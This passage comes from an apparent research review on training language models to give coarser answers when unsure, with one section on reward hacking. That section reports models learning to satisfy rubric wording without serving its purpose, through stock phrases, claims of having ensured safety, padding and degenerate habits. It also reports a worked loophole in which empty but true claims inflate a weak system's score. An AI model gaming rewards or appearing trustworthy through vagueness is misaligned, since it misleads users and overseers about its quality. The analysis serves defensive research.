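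In the second stage, another model turns the scores into phrases such as "probably". A developer can change the style of these phrases without repeating the training. Human evaluators compared the answers on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. On average, they preferred these answers to the strongest alternative's in 96 percent of comparisons, though this does not show that readers relied on the right answers.

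This approach combines easily with coarsening because both can use the same samples. If 3 of 20 answers agree on the day and 17 agree on the year, the model could say, "I'm fairly sure it was 1879, but I don't know the day." Ellinger and Groh suggest this combination, but nobody seems to have tried it. It would also discourage a model from hedging everything, because Liu and colleagues reward the model for expressing as much doubt as it really has. It would not help with errors that the model repeats every time, such as the wrong birth year Gemma gives for Harold Urey, because accurately reporting the model's confidence would make the wrong year look certain.

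### Less detail about less documented people

Ellinger and Groh warn that their method may lead models to abstain or give coarser answers more often about people and regions that their sources cover poorly. They did not measure this, but it is likely. Yona and colleagues found that models get the fine details of obscure subjects right much less often, so a method that works as intended should make models give coarser answers about them.

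The inequality already exists without coarsening. A model that always gives an exact date is wrong more often about a little-known Kenyan politician than about Einstein, but readers can't tell this from its answers. Coarsening replaces some of those errors with missing details, which is better for the reader when the exact date would have been false.

However, a reward could widen the gap more than necessary. Ellinger and Groh's scoring penalises answers that are more precise than Wikidata, so a reward based on it would train a model to withhold details that Wikidata lacks. This would affect poorly documented people most. A trainer could leave answers unscored when they are more precise than Wikidata. They could also report correctness and detail separately for different regions and levels of fame, because an overall average can rise even if the answers about one region have become useless.

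### Making weak systems look trustworthy

A company could also use vagueness deliberately, for example by advertising that 99 percent of its chatbot's claims are true when those claims contain almost no information. Huang and colleagues warn that coarsening could make weak systems "appear trustworthy through vagueness alone".

Readers may not notice when an answer is wrong or worse than another. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated chatbot answers shown with various confidence indicators, which the researchers set high or low for both right and wrong answers. The average rating for perceived accuracy was 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two answers to the same question, one objectively better, and found that people did not always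 trust the better one more. Neither study tested coarse answers, but if people struggle to recognise errors in ordinary answers, they are unlikely to catch them more easily in answers with fewer details to check.

Huang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting three figures together. The table below gives them for the GPT-5.4 answers described earlier. The first column is the share of remaining claims that the evidence supports. The second is the average detail kept across all claims, with original and broader wording credited as before. The third is the same average, but with unsupported claims counted as 0.

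| Policy | Supported, among claims kept | Detail kept | Supported detail kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft unchanged | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Keep or withhold the whole answer | 98.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Coarsen, with fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Coarsen, with chosen thresholds | 98.7% | 93.8% | 92.6% |

Anyone who looked only at the first column would choose the fixed thresholds. The other two columns reveal the cost.

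But these figures leave a loophole, because every broader version counts as 0.6 no matter how little it says. Suppose the evidence supports only 40 percent of a weak system's claims. The system gets −0.20 on Huang and colleagues' overall score, which subtracts a point for each unsupported claim. If it replaced every claim with something empty but true, such as "He was born on some day", its score would rise to 0.60. All its claims would be supported, and its supported detail would rise from 40 to 60 percent. Goren and colleagues' method of weighting a claim by how many people or things it rules out would fix this, because an empty claim would count as almost nothing.

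### Catching faults during training

Good reporting can reveal that a model is vague, but only after training. To prevent vagueness during training, a developer might add a relevance term to the reward, as in some rewards for long answers. In principle, this discourages filler, but it does little to discourage safe generalities, because an answer like "an author" is still relevant to the question "Who wrote this book?"

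The developer could instead tell a judge to reward an "appropriate level of detail". In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe how models learn to satisfy the wording of such a criterion without serving its purpose. A model may repeat the criterion's key words, for example by announcing that it has ensured safety, or write at length to seem complete. Shan and Shao suggest checking whether the judge's scores drift away from human preferences, and whether an answer still scores well when the criterion is reworded, but they do not test these checks. An answer that earns its score with a stock phrase should score lower under the new wording.

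A more active defence is to change the reward as faults appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model for counselling and creative writing. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 recent answers, looked for faults that the reward seemed to encourage, and proposed a penalty for at most one. A third model checked every new answer and subtracted half a point for each of these faults it found. The system dropped a penalty once no answer triggered it.

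Without the penalties, the reward kept rising while quality fell. About 60 percent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". On a separate test of counselling, the model's score peaked at 3.69 and then dropped to 3.39. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. Creative writing showed the same pattern.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding 15,000 pairs of answers to its training data, each with a bad habit in the rejected answer. They then repeated the training, but the new reward model failed too, mostly through different habits. The extra training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used against vagueness might therefore work only until a model learns another way to get a high reward.

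Changing penalties cannot stop a habit before it appears, and checking every answer takes extra computation. Baldo and colleagues did not test them on granularity, where deciding what to penalise is harder. A penalty for "an author" would be easy to write because the phrase would recur, but penalising all coarse answers would do harm, since "1879" is the best answer for a model that does not know the day.

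The model that proposes the penalties is given a sample of answers and their scores, which may not show whether the trained model could have given a more precise correct answer. A trainer could supply this information by sampling more answers to the same question from the original model. If most of them gave the same correct day, the trained model's "1879" would be needlessly vague and could lose points. If they gave different days, "1879" would keep its full reward.
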